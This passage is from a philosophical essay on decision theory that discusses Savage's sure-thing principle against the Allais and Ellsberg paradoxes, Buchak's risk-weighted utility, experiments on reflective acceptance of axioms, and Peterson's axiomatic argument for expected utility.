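| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they don't want to risk a fortune they could have for certain. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because a 10% chance of $2,500,000 looks better than an 11% chance of $500,000. Set the utility of $0 at 0, which we may do because the zero of the scale is free. If the agent maximises expected utility, her preference for gamble 1 over gamble 2 implies

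u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000),

and therefore 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000). Her preference for gamble 4 over gamble 3 implies 0.10 × u($2,500,000) > 0.11 × u($500,000). No utilities satisfy both. It doesn't help to say that extra money is worth less to the rich, since that only changes the utilities. An expected utility maximiser chooses gambles 1 and 3 if $2,500,000 has less than 1.1 times the utility of $500,000, and gambles 2 and 4 if it has more.

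In the table, gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, and so do gambles 3 and 4. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 3 pays the same as gamble 1, and gamble 4 pays the same as gamble 2. So by P2, a person must prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 if and only if they prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4.

Savage admitted that his first answers still attracted him. But he reasoned that if one of tickets 12–100 came up, it would make no difference which gamble he had chosen. He therefore asked whether, if the draw were from tickets 1–11 only, he would prefer $500,000 outright or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the outright sum, so he kept his preference for gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. In doing so, he wrote, "I have corrected an error".

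Pawitan and Lee ask why Savage reversed his preference for gamble 4 and not his preference for gamble 1, since P2 requires only that the two match. They think the preference for gamble 4 agrees with P6 and P7, at least in spirit, and that the attraction of a certain gain conflicts with P6. That seems wrong, because P6 requires only that some division of the states be fine enough, and a ticket with a 1% chance may be too coarse. Savage decided by his preference in the smaller choice. Someone who would rather have the ten chances in eleven should instead keep gamble 4 and give up gamble 1.

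The philosopher John Broome doubts that people can reason their way from "rationality requires P2" to preferences that satisfy it. Dietrich and colleagues find that this doubt doesn't apply to Savage's reasoning, because he reasoned about the gambles without a premise about what rationality requires. So a person can come to satisfy P2 by reasoning, but it is less clear that someone who thinks equally hard and keeps their first answers has made a mistake.

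### Can Allais's choices be reasonable?

P2 gets some of its appeal from being called the sure-thing principle. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out that Savage introduced that principle as an informal idea about dominance, meant to motivate both P2 and P3. The businessman who would buy whichever party won illustrates this idea. But none of Allais's four gambles dominates the alternative on offer, so someone can refuse every dominated act and still choose gambles 1 and 4.

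P2 adds separability, the claim that each part of a gamble contributes to its value independently of the other parts. An objector can say that the parts interact, because ticket 1 is the only ticket that prevents a guaranteed fortune in gamble 2, but is just one of ninety losing tickets in gamble 4.

The table may leave out part of what the agent cares about. If drawing ticket 1 in gamble 2 brings bitter disappointment as well as $0, the outcome differs from the $0 in gamble 4, and the two choices no longer conflict with P2. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that we can still imagine an agent who cares only about money and has Allais's preferences. She too is irrational according to expected utility theory, but it isn't obvious that she is. Redescribing the outcomes also threatens to weaken P2, because if any feature of a gamble may enter the description of its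 outcomes, we can explain away almost any counterexample and P2 rules out little.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that permits such an agent. It values an act by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For an act with three outcomes, whose utilities rise from u₁ to u₂ to u₃,

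value = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂),

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂ and p₃ the probability of getting u₃. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. An agent with r(p) = p² gives possible improvements less weight than their probability, and so pays more attention to the worst case. Suppose the utilities of $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000 are 0, 1 and 2.

| Gamble | Expected utility | Buchak's value with r(p) = p² |
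| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

Gamble 2, for example, gives a 0.99 chance of at least $500,000 and a 0.10 chance of $2,500,000, so its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. The agent prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as Allais predicted. The theory also supports the cautious farmer. At an 80% chance of a wet year, rice has the higher expected utility, 8 against 6.8 for maize. With r(p) = p², however, maize has the higher value, 6 + 0.64 × 1 = 6.64 against 0.64 × 10 = 6.4 for rice.

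Buchak keeps completeness, transitivity and the avoidance of dominated acts. She keeps P2 only for comparisons among acts that share the same order of states from worst to best. Gambles 2 and 3 have different orders, since ticket 1 pays less than ticket 50 in gamble 2 and more in gamble 3. On her view, agents settle for themselves how much weight to give the worst case, just as they settle their own utilities.

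An agent with Allais's preferences may fail to follow the plan she prefers if the lottery unfolds in stages. Suppose she first learns whether her ticket is one of 12–100. If it is not, she chooses between $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Her situation is then the same whether tickets 12–100 would have paid $500,000 or nothing. If she takes the sure $500,000 in both cases, she has in effect played gambles 1 and 3, although at the start she preferred gamble 4 to gamble 3. She would pay a fee beforehand to commit herself to gamble 4, which would leave her worse off, by the amount of the fee, than if she had stuck to that plan without it. The economist Peter Hammond based an argument for separability on behaviour of this kind.

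*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* responds with a dilemma about the agent's ends. If she values some gambles in their own right, and not just for what they may bring, then taking the sure sum serves the ends she has when she chooses, so she isn't failing to serve them. If she values only outcomes, then paying the fee is a real failure, but she can avoid it by carrying out her original plan at no charge. The argument for separability works only if she is both unable to stick to the plan and at fault for abandoning it. However, anyone who takes the first option and accepts that gambles can be ends in themselves will find it hard to defend even the least disputed principles of choice.

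### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's agent knows all the probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg attacked P2 with a case in which she doesn't. She draws one ball from an urn that holds 90. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion she doesn't know.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
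| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Each time they pick the bet whose chance they know, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow. If they maximise expected utility, the first preference implies

P(red) > P(black),

and the second implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > P(red). No probabilities satisfy both, and since only two prizes appear, changing the utilities can't help. P2 forbids the pattern because the yellow column is the same within each pair.

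Buchak's theory doesn't allow it either, because an agent who weights a single probability function still prefers the likelier of two bets on the same prize. In a theory that does allow it, the agent has a range of probabilities and values each bet by its lowest expected utility within that range. Suppose she thinks there are between 20 and 40 black balls. If winning has utility 1 and losing 0, the bet on red is worth 30/90 to her and the bet on black only 20/90. The bet on black or yellow is worth 60/90, but the bet on red or yellow is worth only 50/90, since there might be only 20 yellow balls. Economists call this dislike of bets with unknown chances ambiguity aversion.

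One defence of Savage compares two plans that depend on the toss of a fair coin. Under plan A, the agent bets on red if the coin lands heads and on black or yellow if it lands tails. Under plan B, she bets on black if it lands heads and on red or yellow if it lands tails. Someone with Ellsberg's preferences prefers plan A's bet however the coin lands. Yet both plans win with probability 1/2 whichever ball she draws, so it seems absurd to prefer plan A. Pawitan and Lee give a similar argument about Allais. If someone plays two of the gambles on a single draw, gambles 1 and 4 together pay the same as gambles 2 and 3 together, whichever ticket is drawn.

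These arguments show less than they seem to. Each assumes that the agent's preferences between the parts settle her preference between the packages, which is separability again. The agent who ranks options by their lowest expected utility is indifferent between the two plans. In plan A she knows the chances of winning both bets, and they average 1/2. In plan B she knows neither chance, but each extra black ball raises the chance of winning the bet on black by as much as it lowers the chance of winning the bet on red or yellow, so the average is again 1/2.

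Zappia reports in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* that Savage never really engaged with the problem in print. Ellsberg and two other critics of the early 1960s, William Fellner and Cedric Smith, supported the subjective approach to probability but could not understand why Savage insisted on such a strict version of it.

The argument for strictness is that an agent needs some basis for deciding, and a single probability function makes all her decisions consistent with one another. The argument against it is that a single number can't distinguish a well-founded estimate from a guess. A farmer with a century of rainfall records and one who arrived last week might both say "one half". Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, treats the orthodox theory as essentially correct for an agent who has reached a judgement on everything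 relevant to her decision and has thought through what those judgements imply. He adds that people are rarely in that position and aren't obliged to have an opinion about everything.

### Whether people accept P2 on reflection

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky confirmed Allais's pattern in many surveys and built a rival theory to describe it. They still called such departures from expected utility "normatively unacceptable", as Dietrich and colleagues note, and thought people normally correct them once they notice. Savage's change of mind fits this view. Experimenters have tried to find out whether other people would change their minds as he did.

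*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that the early attempts, in the 1960s and 1970s, used small samples and weak or no incentives, and that experimenters often steered the reconsideration. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people explicit arguments for the axiom, and the violations persisted. In 2024 Humphrey and Kruse also gave their subjects Savage's arguments and replicated this result.

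*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022) reports a stricter test. The experimenters explained six axioms about lotteries, including transitivity, independence and branch independence, using coloured circles instead of mathematics. (Branch independence is P2 for known probabilities: replacing what two lotteries have in common must not reverse the preference between them.) For each axiom, subjects chose whether to have it applied to a relevant decision or to decide for themselves, with real money at stake. The list also contained six meaningless rules and six "control axioms", each the reverse of a real one. Reversed transitivity, for example, picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. The control axioms were meant to catch people who would agree to any rule.

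Subjects then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, in problems likely to lead them to violate the axioms. If their choices violated an axiom they had adopted, the experimenters showed them the conflict. The subjects could then change their choices, drop the axiom, do some of both or change nothing.

| Result, all six axioms together | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Chose to follow a real axiom | about 85% |
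| Chose to follow a control axiom | about 10% |
| Violations in which the subject changed the lottery choices to fit the axiom | 47% |
| Violations in which the subject gave up the axiom | 13% |
| Violations left as they were | just over a third |

People who had adopted an axiom broke it about as often as people who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck take the 47% as cases in which subjects regarded their own choices as mistakes, but they do not claim that violations are mistakes in general. They also ran a shorter online experiment on independence alone. Subjects who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom, which fits poorly with the idea that people come to accept it by thinking harder.

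The pooled figures combine results that differ between axioms, and the difference matters for P2. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data axiom by axiom, asking whether people were more likely to revise choices that broke a real axiom than choices that broke a control axiom. They found this effect for transitivity and for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a lottery chosen from three options also be chosen when one of the others is removed, but found no robust effect for independence or branch independence. Their new experiment, with 451 participants, tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it provides no further evidence about P2.

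It would be rash to conclude that people reject P2 on reflection, because Bayle and colleagues also found no robust effect for stochastic dominance, the rule of choosing the lottery that gives a better chance of winning more than any given sum. Hardly anyone rejects that rule on principle. The researchers suspect that people have trouble seeing violations that involve complicated lotteries, even when someone points them out. On the other hand, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports the complaints that absurd control axioms may have made the real ones look better than they are, and that the design gave subjects no reasons for rejecting an axiom, such as the regret they might expect to feel.

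How much this bears on rationality depends on what a norm is. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Dietrich and colleagues discuss, calls behaviour rational for a person if she doesn't wish to change it after someone has explained the analysis to her. On that definition, the experiments measure rationality directly, and P2 binds only some people. If instead a norm can bind people who reject it, a poll can't refute P2, just as widespread errors in arithmetic don't refute arithmetic. Savage compared his axioms to logic, in which someone who accepts the premises must accept what follows. But such an argument doesn't commit a person who understands P2 and doesn't accept it. Defending or criticising her then requires reasons for or against P2 itself, which the theorem doesn't supply.

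The experiments also can't show which preference to correct. If someone chooses gambles 1 and 4, her choices violate P2, but an adviser who "corrects" them to gambles 1 and 3 is guessing what she prefers in the smaller choice. Dietrich and colleagues use this point against economists who want policy to correct people's errors.

### Beliefs that preferences leave open

According to Savage, if an agent accepts all seven postulates, her preferences reveal her probabilities. The mathematician Robert Aumann challenged this in a 1971 letter to Savage. In his example, a man's wife needs a dangerous operation, and the man thinks she has an even chance of surviving it. He can choose to receive $100 if she survives or $100 if a fair coin lands heads. He may well prefer the bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him without her. Savage's method would then imply that he considers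 her survival more likely than heads, although he considers them equally likely.

If $100 is worth 1 to him when she lives and 0.1 when she dies, the bet on her survival is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A ticket for a fraction p of the dial is worth p × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55p. The two are equal when p is about 0.91, so Savage's method would assign him a probability of about 0.91 for her survival, although he believes it is 0.5.

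P3 and P4 don't rule this out. P3 requires the man to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and P4 requires him to prefer betting on the same one of two events whatever the prize. He meets both requirements if his wife's death reduces the value to him of every sum of money by the same proportion.

The farmer's case shows the problem precisely. We gave her a probability of 1/2 for each kind of year. We could instead give her probabilities of 2/3 for a wet year and 1/3 for a dry one, and multiply all her utilities by 3/4 in wet years and by 3/2 in dry years.

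| Crop | Wet year | Dry year | Expected utility at 2/3 and 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rice | 7.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sorghum | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Maize | 5.25 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Barley | 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The expected utilities are the same as before. This holds for every act, including the imaginary ones, because each outcome still adds the same amount to an act's expected utility (2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 and 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2). The farmer is also still indifferent between a prize if the year is wet and the same prize on four of the eight tickets. In general, we can replace her probabilities P with any others, Q, that give no possible state a probability of zero, if we multiply the utilities in each state s by P(s)/Q(s).

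One farmer thinks a wet year is twice as likely as a dry one, and values every harvest twice as much in a dry year because her neighbours are hungry. Another thinks wet and dry years are equally likely and values harvests equally in both. The two farmers have the same preferences. Savage's uniqueness result assigns both of them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, because it allows only utilities that are the same in every state. That restriction is a convention for describing preferences, and we can't tell from a farmer's preferences whether her values satisfy it. Preferences among acts alone therefore don't fix her beliefs.

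The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that even the convention can give two different sets of probabilities. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 200 in the other, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first state and winning a dollar in the second. If we treat a dollar as having the same utility in both states, her probabilities are 1/2 and 1/2. But 100 yen is worth a dollar in the first state and half a dollar in the second, so she values a yen in the first state twice as highly as a yen in the second. If we treat a yen as having the same utility in both states, her probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Her preferences are the same in both cases, and they meet Savage's condition whether we describe the prizes in dollars or in yen.

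The economist Edi Karni, with David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, proposed to recover the farmer's beliefs by also asking how she would choose if she knew that wet and dry years were equally likely. If she would then give up two sacks in a wet year to gain one in a dry year, a sack is worth twice as much to her in a dry year as in a wet one. This assumes a range where each extra sack in the same kind of year is worth the same to her. Since she is actually indifferent between equal bets on the two kinds of year, her probability for a wet year must be 2/3. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane likewise get a unique probability from imaginary lotteries that determine the state as well as the prize, so that the agent can compare a good harvest in a wet year with a modest one in a dry year.

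Both methods work, but they rely on something other than choices the agent could face, since nobody can offer the farmer a lottery over the weather. A follower of Savage who wanted to ground belief in choice therefore has to give up part of that aim. Someone willing to learn the farmer's beliefs by asking her gives up less, but could then ask her directly how likely she thinks rain is.

### Impossible acts and endless events

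Savage replied to Aumann that he could contemplate the wife dying in the medical sense and yet returning to her husband in good health. If an outcome includes everything the man cares about, then "$100 and a living wife" can be paired with any state, even the one in which she dies.

The theorem needs this because it compares outcomes through constant acts. Gaifman and Liu show how strange these acts are with an example of Savage's own. A man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. If he adds the sixth egg and it is good, he gets a six-egg omelette. The constant act for that outcome yields a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. Or suppose a traveller chooses to fly and finds the flight cancelled. One outcome of flying is arriving by plane at a certain time, and the theorem needs an act that yields this outcome, or one of the same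 value, even when no plane leaves. Gaifman and Liu grant that a person can imagine such acts, but they find it unrealistic that he must take them seriously enough to rank them alongside ordinary ones.

The same requirement blocks the easy defence of Allais's choices, which counts disappointment as part of the outcome. If one outcome is "$0 and disappointment at losing an almost certain win", the constant act for that outcome yields it in every state. But that act gives no chance of winning, so it can't produce disappointment at losing an almost certain win.

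Gaifman and Liu need only two constant acts, such as receiving $0 and receiving $1,000 whatever the weather, which can be given utilities 0 and 1. The farmer then considers an act that yields the maize harvest in a dry year and $0 otherwise. If she finds it as good as receiving $1,000 on 0.3 of the dial and $0 on the rest, and a dry year has probability 0.5, the utility of the harvest is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. She never has to imagine a dry-year harvest in a wet year. The method covers only acts with finitely many outcomes, which Gaifman and Liu think is all that a theory of real decisions needs. It doesn't answer Aumann's objection, because $1,000 might still be worth more to her in a dry year.

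They also reduce the number of events required. Savage's version needs at least as many events as there are points on a line, but theirs can use an infinite list of events, which they build by starting with finitely many states and splitting them repeatedly. They show that such a model may contain no event with a probability of exactly 1/2. Savage's method of halving then fails, but their proof needs only events with probabilities arbitrarily close to 1/2.

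Savage's theorem still needs infinitely many events, because preferences over a finite set usually don't fully determine the probabilities, even if we take the utilities as known. If we know only that the farmer ranks maize above the other three crops in her table, her probability for a wet year could be anything between 4/11 and 2/3. Her ranking of infinitely many tickets on the dial narrows this to a single number.

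Gaifman and Liu doubt that anyone decides by consulting such a ranking. The man with the eggs asks himself how likely the sixth egg is to be rotten and how much he minds washing a saucer, then forms his preference from the answers.

In *Savage Revisited*, the statistician Glenn Shafer (1986) argues that Savage's case relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted, and that calling the postulates norms doesn't protect them. In his view, people often have no preferences to consult before they analyse a problem. They construct their preferences and probabilities during the analysis, along with the set of states in which they frame the problem. He therefore treats an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the agent's problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance.

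The farmer who sets the chance of rain equal to four tickets out of eight is treating the weather like a spin of the dial's pointer. The analogy is good if she has a century of rainfall records from her own valley. With no records, her situation is more like a bet on Ellsberg's black balls, and she may do better to reason from how much grain her family needs to get through a bad year. Shafer holds that the analogy is only sometimes convincing, and that in some cases other arguments are stronger.

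## Calculating the value of an act from given utilities: Peterson's direct argument

Someone whose choices violate Savage's postulates learns that she must change at least one preference, but not which one. Peterson wants an argument that can determine which. He takes her probabilities and utilities as given and sets out to prove that the value of an act is its expected utility. The proof assumes neither the independence axiom nor the sure-thing principle, the two premises that Allais's gambles put in doubt.

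According to *A Philosophical Assessment of Decision Theory*, classical decision theory also took the values of outcomes as given and derived preferences among uncertain acts from them. Peterson returns to this older approach but supports it with axioms.

### Four versions of the argument

In the first version, from 2002, Peterson breaks the expected utility rule into a sequence of smaller rules, each meant to be reasonable on its own. He calls them transformative decision rules because they turn one description of a decision problem into another instead of picking an act. One such rule splits a state into two.

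The 2004 paper replaces this sequence with axioms and introduces the labels "ex ante" for Peterson's approach and "ex post" for Savage's. A commenter under *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* counts six axioms in it, the first of which assumes little more than that the agent can state her problem.

Peterson's 2008 monograph, *Non-Bayesian Decision Theory*, has a misleading title, since he agrees that rational agents maximise subjective expected utility. He rejects only the orthodox view of where probabilities and utilities come from, and thinks an agent need only consider her preferences among outcomes that are certain.

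Peterson's 2009 textbook reduces the argument to four axioms. In the 2017 edition, he presents it directly after a section on why it is rational to maximise expected utility and before he discusses the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes.

### The four axioms

We call the overall utility of an act its value, to distinguish it from the utilities of outcomes. The axioms are as follows.

1. If all the outcomes of an act have utility u, the value of the act is u.
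2. If one act has a better outcome than another in every state, and each state has the same probability under both acts, the first act has the higher value.
3. We can restate any decision problem as one with equally probable states without changing the value of any act.
4. For any small loss t there is a gain b such that an act keeps its value if we lower its utility by t in one of two equally probable states and raise it by b in the other. The size of b depends only on t.

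Axiom 1 puts acts and outcomes on the same scale. Axiom 2 needs the clause about probabilities because Peterson lets the probability of a state depend on the act. Suppose the farmer is deciding whether to fence her field. Whether or not goats get in, she is better off without a fence because she saves its cost. But goats are much more likely to get in without a fence, so she may still have good reason to build one.

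Axiom 2 is weaker than a ban on dominated acts, because it applies only when one act is better in every state. It does not require the farmer to choose maize at (7, 6) over the weaker strain at (7, 5), since the two do equally well in a wet year.

To apply axiom 3, she can use the dial from Savage's proof. If a wet year has probability 0.8, she divides the wet states into four equally probable parts according to where the pointer stops, and keeps the dry states as a fifth. A crop that yielded 7 in a wet year now yields 7 in each of four states. The axiom allows this because the pointer doesn't affect her harvest.

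Peterson calls axiom 4 the trade-off principle. The axiom does not specify how large b is. It allows b to be a hundred times t, for example.

### Why the gain must equal the loss

Take an act that is worth 9 if a coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, or (9, 4) for short. Suppose it takes a gain of 1.5 to offset a loss of 1. We lower heads by 1 and raise tails by 1.5, which gives (8, 5.5). Then we lower tails by 1 and raise heads by 1.5, which gives (9.5, 4.5). By axiom 4, neither step changes the value. But (9.5, 4.5) is better than (9, 4) however the coin lands, so by axiom 2 it must have a higher value.

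A gain of 0.5 leads to the opposite contradiction. The act goes from (9, 4) to (8, 4.5) and then to (8.5, 3.5), which is worse on both sides of the coin and yet supposedly just as good. In general, the two exchanges take (x, y) to

(x − t, y + b) and then to (x − t + b, y + b − t),

so each state changes by b − t. The axioms conflict unless b = t.

With more than two states, these two exchanges would leave the other states unchanged, so axiom 2 would not apply. We can instead go round all the states once, taking t from each and giving b to the next. Every state then loses t and gains b, and the same contradiction follows.

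The argument is most persuasive when the units matter in themselves. Suppose a health official always finds a plan equal in value to one that saves one fewer life if a coin lands heads and two more if it lands tails. He should also be indifferent to the reverse exchange. If he makes both exchanges, he saves one more life whichever way the coin lands, yet he has to regard the result as no better than his original plan.

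### Levelling an act

Once gains and losses trade one for one, we can even out the utilities of any act whose states are equally probable. Consider an act worth 12 with probability 1/4 and 4 with probability 3/4. Using Axiom 3, we can rewrite it as an act with four equally probable states, one worth 12 and three worth 4.

| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
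| Start | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Move 2 from state 1 to state 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Move 2 from state 1 to state 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Move 2 from state 1 to state 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

By axiom 1, the last row has a value of 6. No step changed the value, so the original act also has a value of 6. This equals its expected utility, 1/4 × 12 + 3/4 × 4. If axiom 4 covers only very small losses, we can make each move of 2 in two hundred steps of 0.01.

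The same method works for any act with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. Levelling keeps the total utility fixed, so with n equally probable states the value is the total divided by n. An outcome with probability k/n appears in k of the states, so it contributes k/n times its utility. If the chance of a wet year is 80%, maize becomes (7, 7, 7, 7, 6) and levels to 6.8, while rice becomes (10, 10, 10, 10, 0) and levels to 8.

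In the 2002 paper, Peterson claims that his procedure resolves Allais's paradox in a way that arguments like Savage's cannot. One difference is that the direct argument shows which preference is faulty. Since the utilities are given, an agent who chooses gambles 1 and 4 is wrong to choose gamble 1 if $2,500,000 has more than 1.1 times the utility of $500,000, and wrong to choose gamble 4 if it has less.

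Irrational probabilities need another step. Suppose the chance of a wet year is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. No number of equally probable states can represent this exactly, so axiom 3 is strictly false here. But we can use axiom 2 to bound the value of rice between the values of acts that we can level. We use the dial to pick out an event of probability 0.70 that happens only in wet years, and compare rice with an act worth 9.99 if that event happens and −0.01 otherwise. Rice is better in every state, and the other act levels to 6.99, so rice is worth more than 6.99. We get an upper limit from an event of probability 0.71 that includes every wet year, and an act worth 10.01 if it happens and 0.01 otherwise. This act is better than rice in every state and levels to 7.11, so rice is worth less than 7.11. With finer events and smaller adjustments, the two limits converge on the expected utility of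 rice, about 7.071.

### If the offsetting gain varies with the level

Axiom 4 is stronger than it sounds, which makes it easy to accept. Some gain on tails would surely make up for a slight loss on heads, but the gain needed might depend on how good the two outcomes already are. The axiom rules out this dependence, and the proof fails if we allow it.

The geometric mean, for example, satisfies the weaker claim. For a coin flip, it is the square root of the product of the two utilities, so (9, 4) is worth √36 = 6 instead of its expected utility, 6.5. For other probabilities, we raise each utility to the power of its probability and multiply the results. If all the utilities are positive, this rule satisfies the first three axioms, because an act worth u in every state has a value of u, improving every state raises the value, and splitting a state into equally probable parts makes no difference.

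There is also always a gain that offsets a small loss. If heads falls from 9 to 8, tails has to rise from 4 to 4.5, since 9 × 4 and 8 × 4.5 are both 36. If heads then falls from 8 to 7, tails has to rise by about another 0.64. The double exchange that ruled out unequal rates creates no problem here, because taking 0.5 from tails and giving 1 to heads at (8, 4.5) returns the act to (9, 4).

The best reply is that the geometric mean depends on where we put the zero of the utility scale. Suppose the alternative to the coin flip is an outcome worth 6.1 for certain. The geometric mean ranks the certain outcome higher, since the coin flip is worth only 6. If we add 5 to every utility, which moves only the zero, the coin flip becomes (14, 9). Its value is now √126, or about 11.22, which is higher than the certain outcome's 11.1. If the zero is arbitrary, moving it should not reverse anyone's preferences.

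Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, turns this into a general principle that the true ranking of risky prospects should stay the same if we add the same number to all the utilities or multiply them all by the same positive number. He finds it natural to accept this principle even when expected utilities are undefined.

The reply works only if the scale has no special zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explain, ratios of utility would be meaningful if a rational agent's ranking had to include a privileged option with zero utility. This could be a problem for Peterson because he doesn't derive his utilities from choices among lotteries, which would leave the zero arbitrary. A measure of value from another source might have a natural zero, such as a harvest on which the farmer's family just survives.

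Even then, the geometric mean gives strange results when utilities are close to zero. It gives rice a value of 0 if there is any chance of a dry year, however small, because the harvest in a dry year has a utility of 0.

### If it matters which outcome is better

The second rival does not need a special zero. It gives the better of two equally probable outcomes a weight of 0.4 and the worse one 0.6, so (9, 4) is worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6. Adding 5 to both outcomes raises the value by 5, to 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 9 = 11. This rule is Buchak's theory with r(1/2) = 0.4.

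Under this rule, a gain of 2/3 in the worse outcome always offsets a loss of 1 in the better one, whatever their levels, as long as the better outcome stays better. We can even use this rate to make the act's two outcomes equal.

| Rule | Levelling the coin flip | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | (9, 4), (8, 5), (7, 6), (6.5, 6.5) | 6.5 |
| Geometric mean | (9, 4), (8, 4.5), (7, 5.14), (6, 6) | 6 |
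| Weight of 0.4 on the better outcome | (9, 4), (8, 4.67), (7, 5.33), (6, 6) | 6 |

So a constant rate is not enough to establish expected utility. Peterson's proof lowers heads first and then tails, using the same rate both times. But tails is still the worse outcome at (8, 4.67), so under this rule the agent needs a gain of 1.5 on heads to make up for a loss of 1 on tails. If we make the second exchange at 2/3, we get (8.67, 3.67), with a value of about 5.67. The agent would refuse that exchange, so the proof does not show that her preferences are contradictory.

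Axiom 4 has to cover losses from the worse outcome as well as the better one. Levelling uses only losses from the better outcome, since it always moves utility from a better state to a worse one. But the proof that b = t also uses a loss from the worse outcome. If we restricted axiom 4 to small losses from the better outcome to make it easier to accept, the 0.4 rule would satisfy the restricted axiom and all the others.

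Goodsell's third principle, that reversing the sign of every utility should reverse the ranking, does exclude the 0.4 rule. Under that rule, a certain 6.2 ranks above the coin flip, whose value is 6. With the signs reversed, the coin flip is (−9, −4) and its value is 0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × (−9) = −7, so the certain outcome, now −6.2, still ranks higher. A cautious agent could answer that caution leads her to prefer the safer option among losses as well as gains. It is hard to see why she should accept the principle unless she already rejects caution.

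### How strong the axiom has to be

For the proof to work, the rate of exchange must not depend on how good the two outcomes are or on which of them is better. The geometric mean violates the first condition and the 0.4 rule violates the second.

| Rule | Gain that offsets a loss of 1 from the 9 | The same, after adding 5 to both outcomes | Gain that offsets a loss of 1 from the 4 | Satisfies independence |
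| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0.5 | 0.69 | 3 | Yes |
| Weight of 0.4 on the better outcome | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.5 | No |

The geometric mean satisfies independence because ranking acts by it is the same as ranking them by the expected logarithm of their utilities. Someone who ranks acts this way maximises expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, but the utility function that represents her preferences is the logarithm of the one Peterson starts with. Given von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms, independence implies only that she averages some increasing function of the given utilities, not necessarily the utilities themselves.

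Peterson's axioms imply this, and they also imply independence, because if the value of each act is its expected utility, mixing two acts with the same third act cannot change their order. He doesn't list independence among his premises, but his fourth axiom, taken with the other three, is stronger than independence, as we should expect, since he is trying to prove more. For the cautious farmer's dry-year maize harvest, von Neumann and Morgenstern would use 8 in the average, the number that represents her preferences, while Peterson would use 6, which measures how good she thinks the harvest is.

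Other derivations rely on a similar assumption. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) argues that three results that researchers developed independently amount to the same piece of mathematics. They are de Finetti's betting argument, a version of subjective expected utility due to Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, and the principle in finance that prices must not allow a riskless profit. All three establish Cauchy's equation for certainty equivalents, where the certainty equivalent of an act is the sure amount that is exactly as good as the act. The equation is

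V(f + g) = V(f) + V(g),

where f + g is the act that yields the sum of what f and g yield in each state. Peterson's axioms lead to the same equation. With n equally probable states, the value of an act is its total utility divided by n, and totals add up.

Someone who accepts independence and regards both the zero and the unit of utility as arbitrary can reach Peterson's conclusion another way. Independence requires her to average some function of the given utilities, and only a plain average of the utilities themselves is compatible with both an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. The arbitrary zero rules out the logarithm but allows some exponential functions. For example, she could average −2^(−u) and convert the result back to the original scale, which would make (9, 4) worth about 4.96. Adding 5 to both outcomes then adds exactly 5 to the value. But doubling them raises it to only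 about 9.0 instead of 9.91, so the arbitrary unit rules out this function too.

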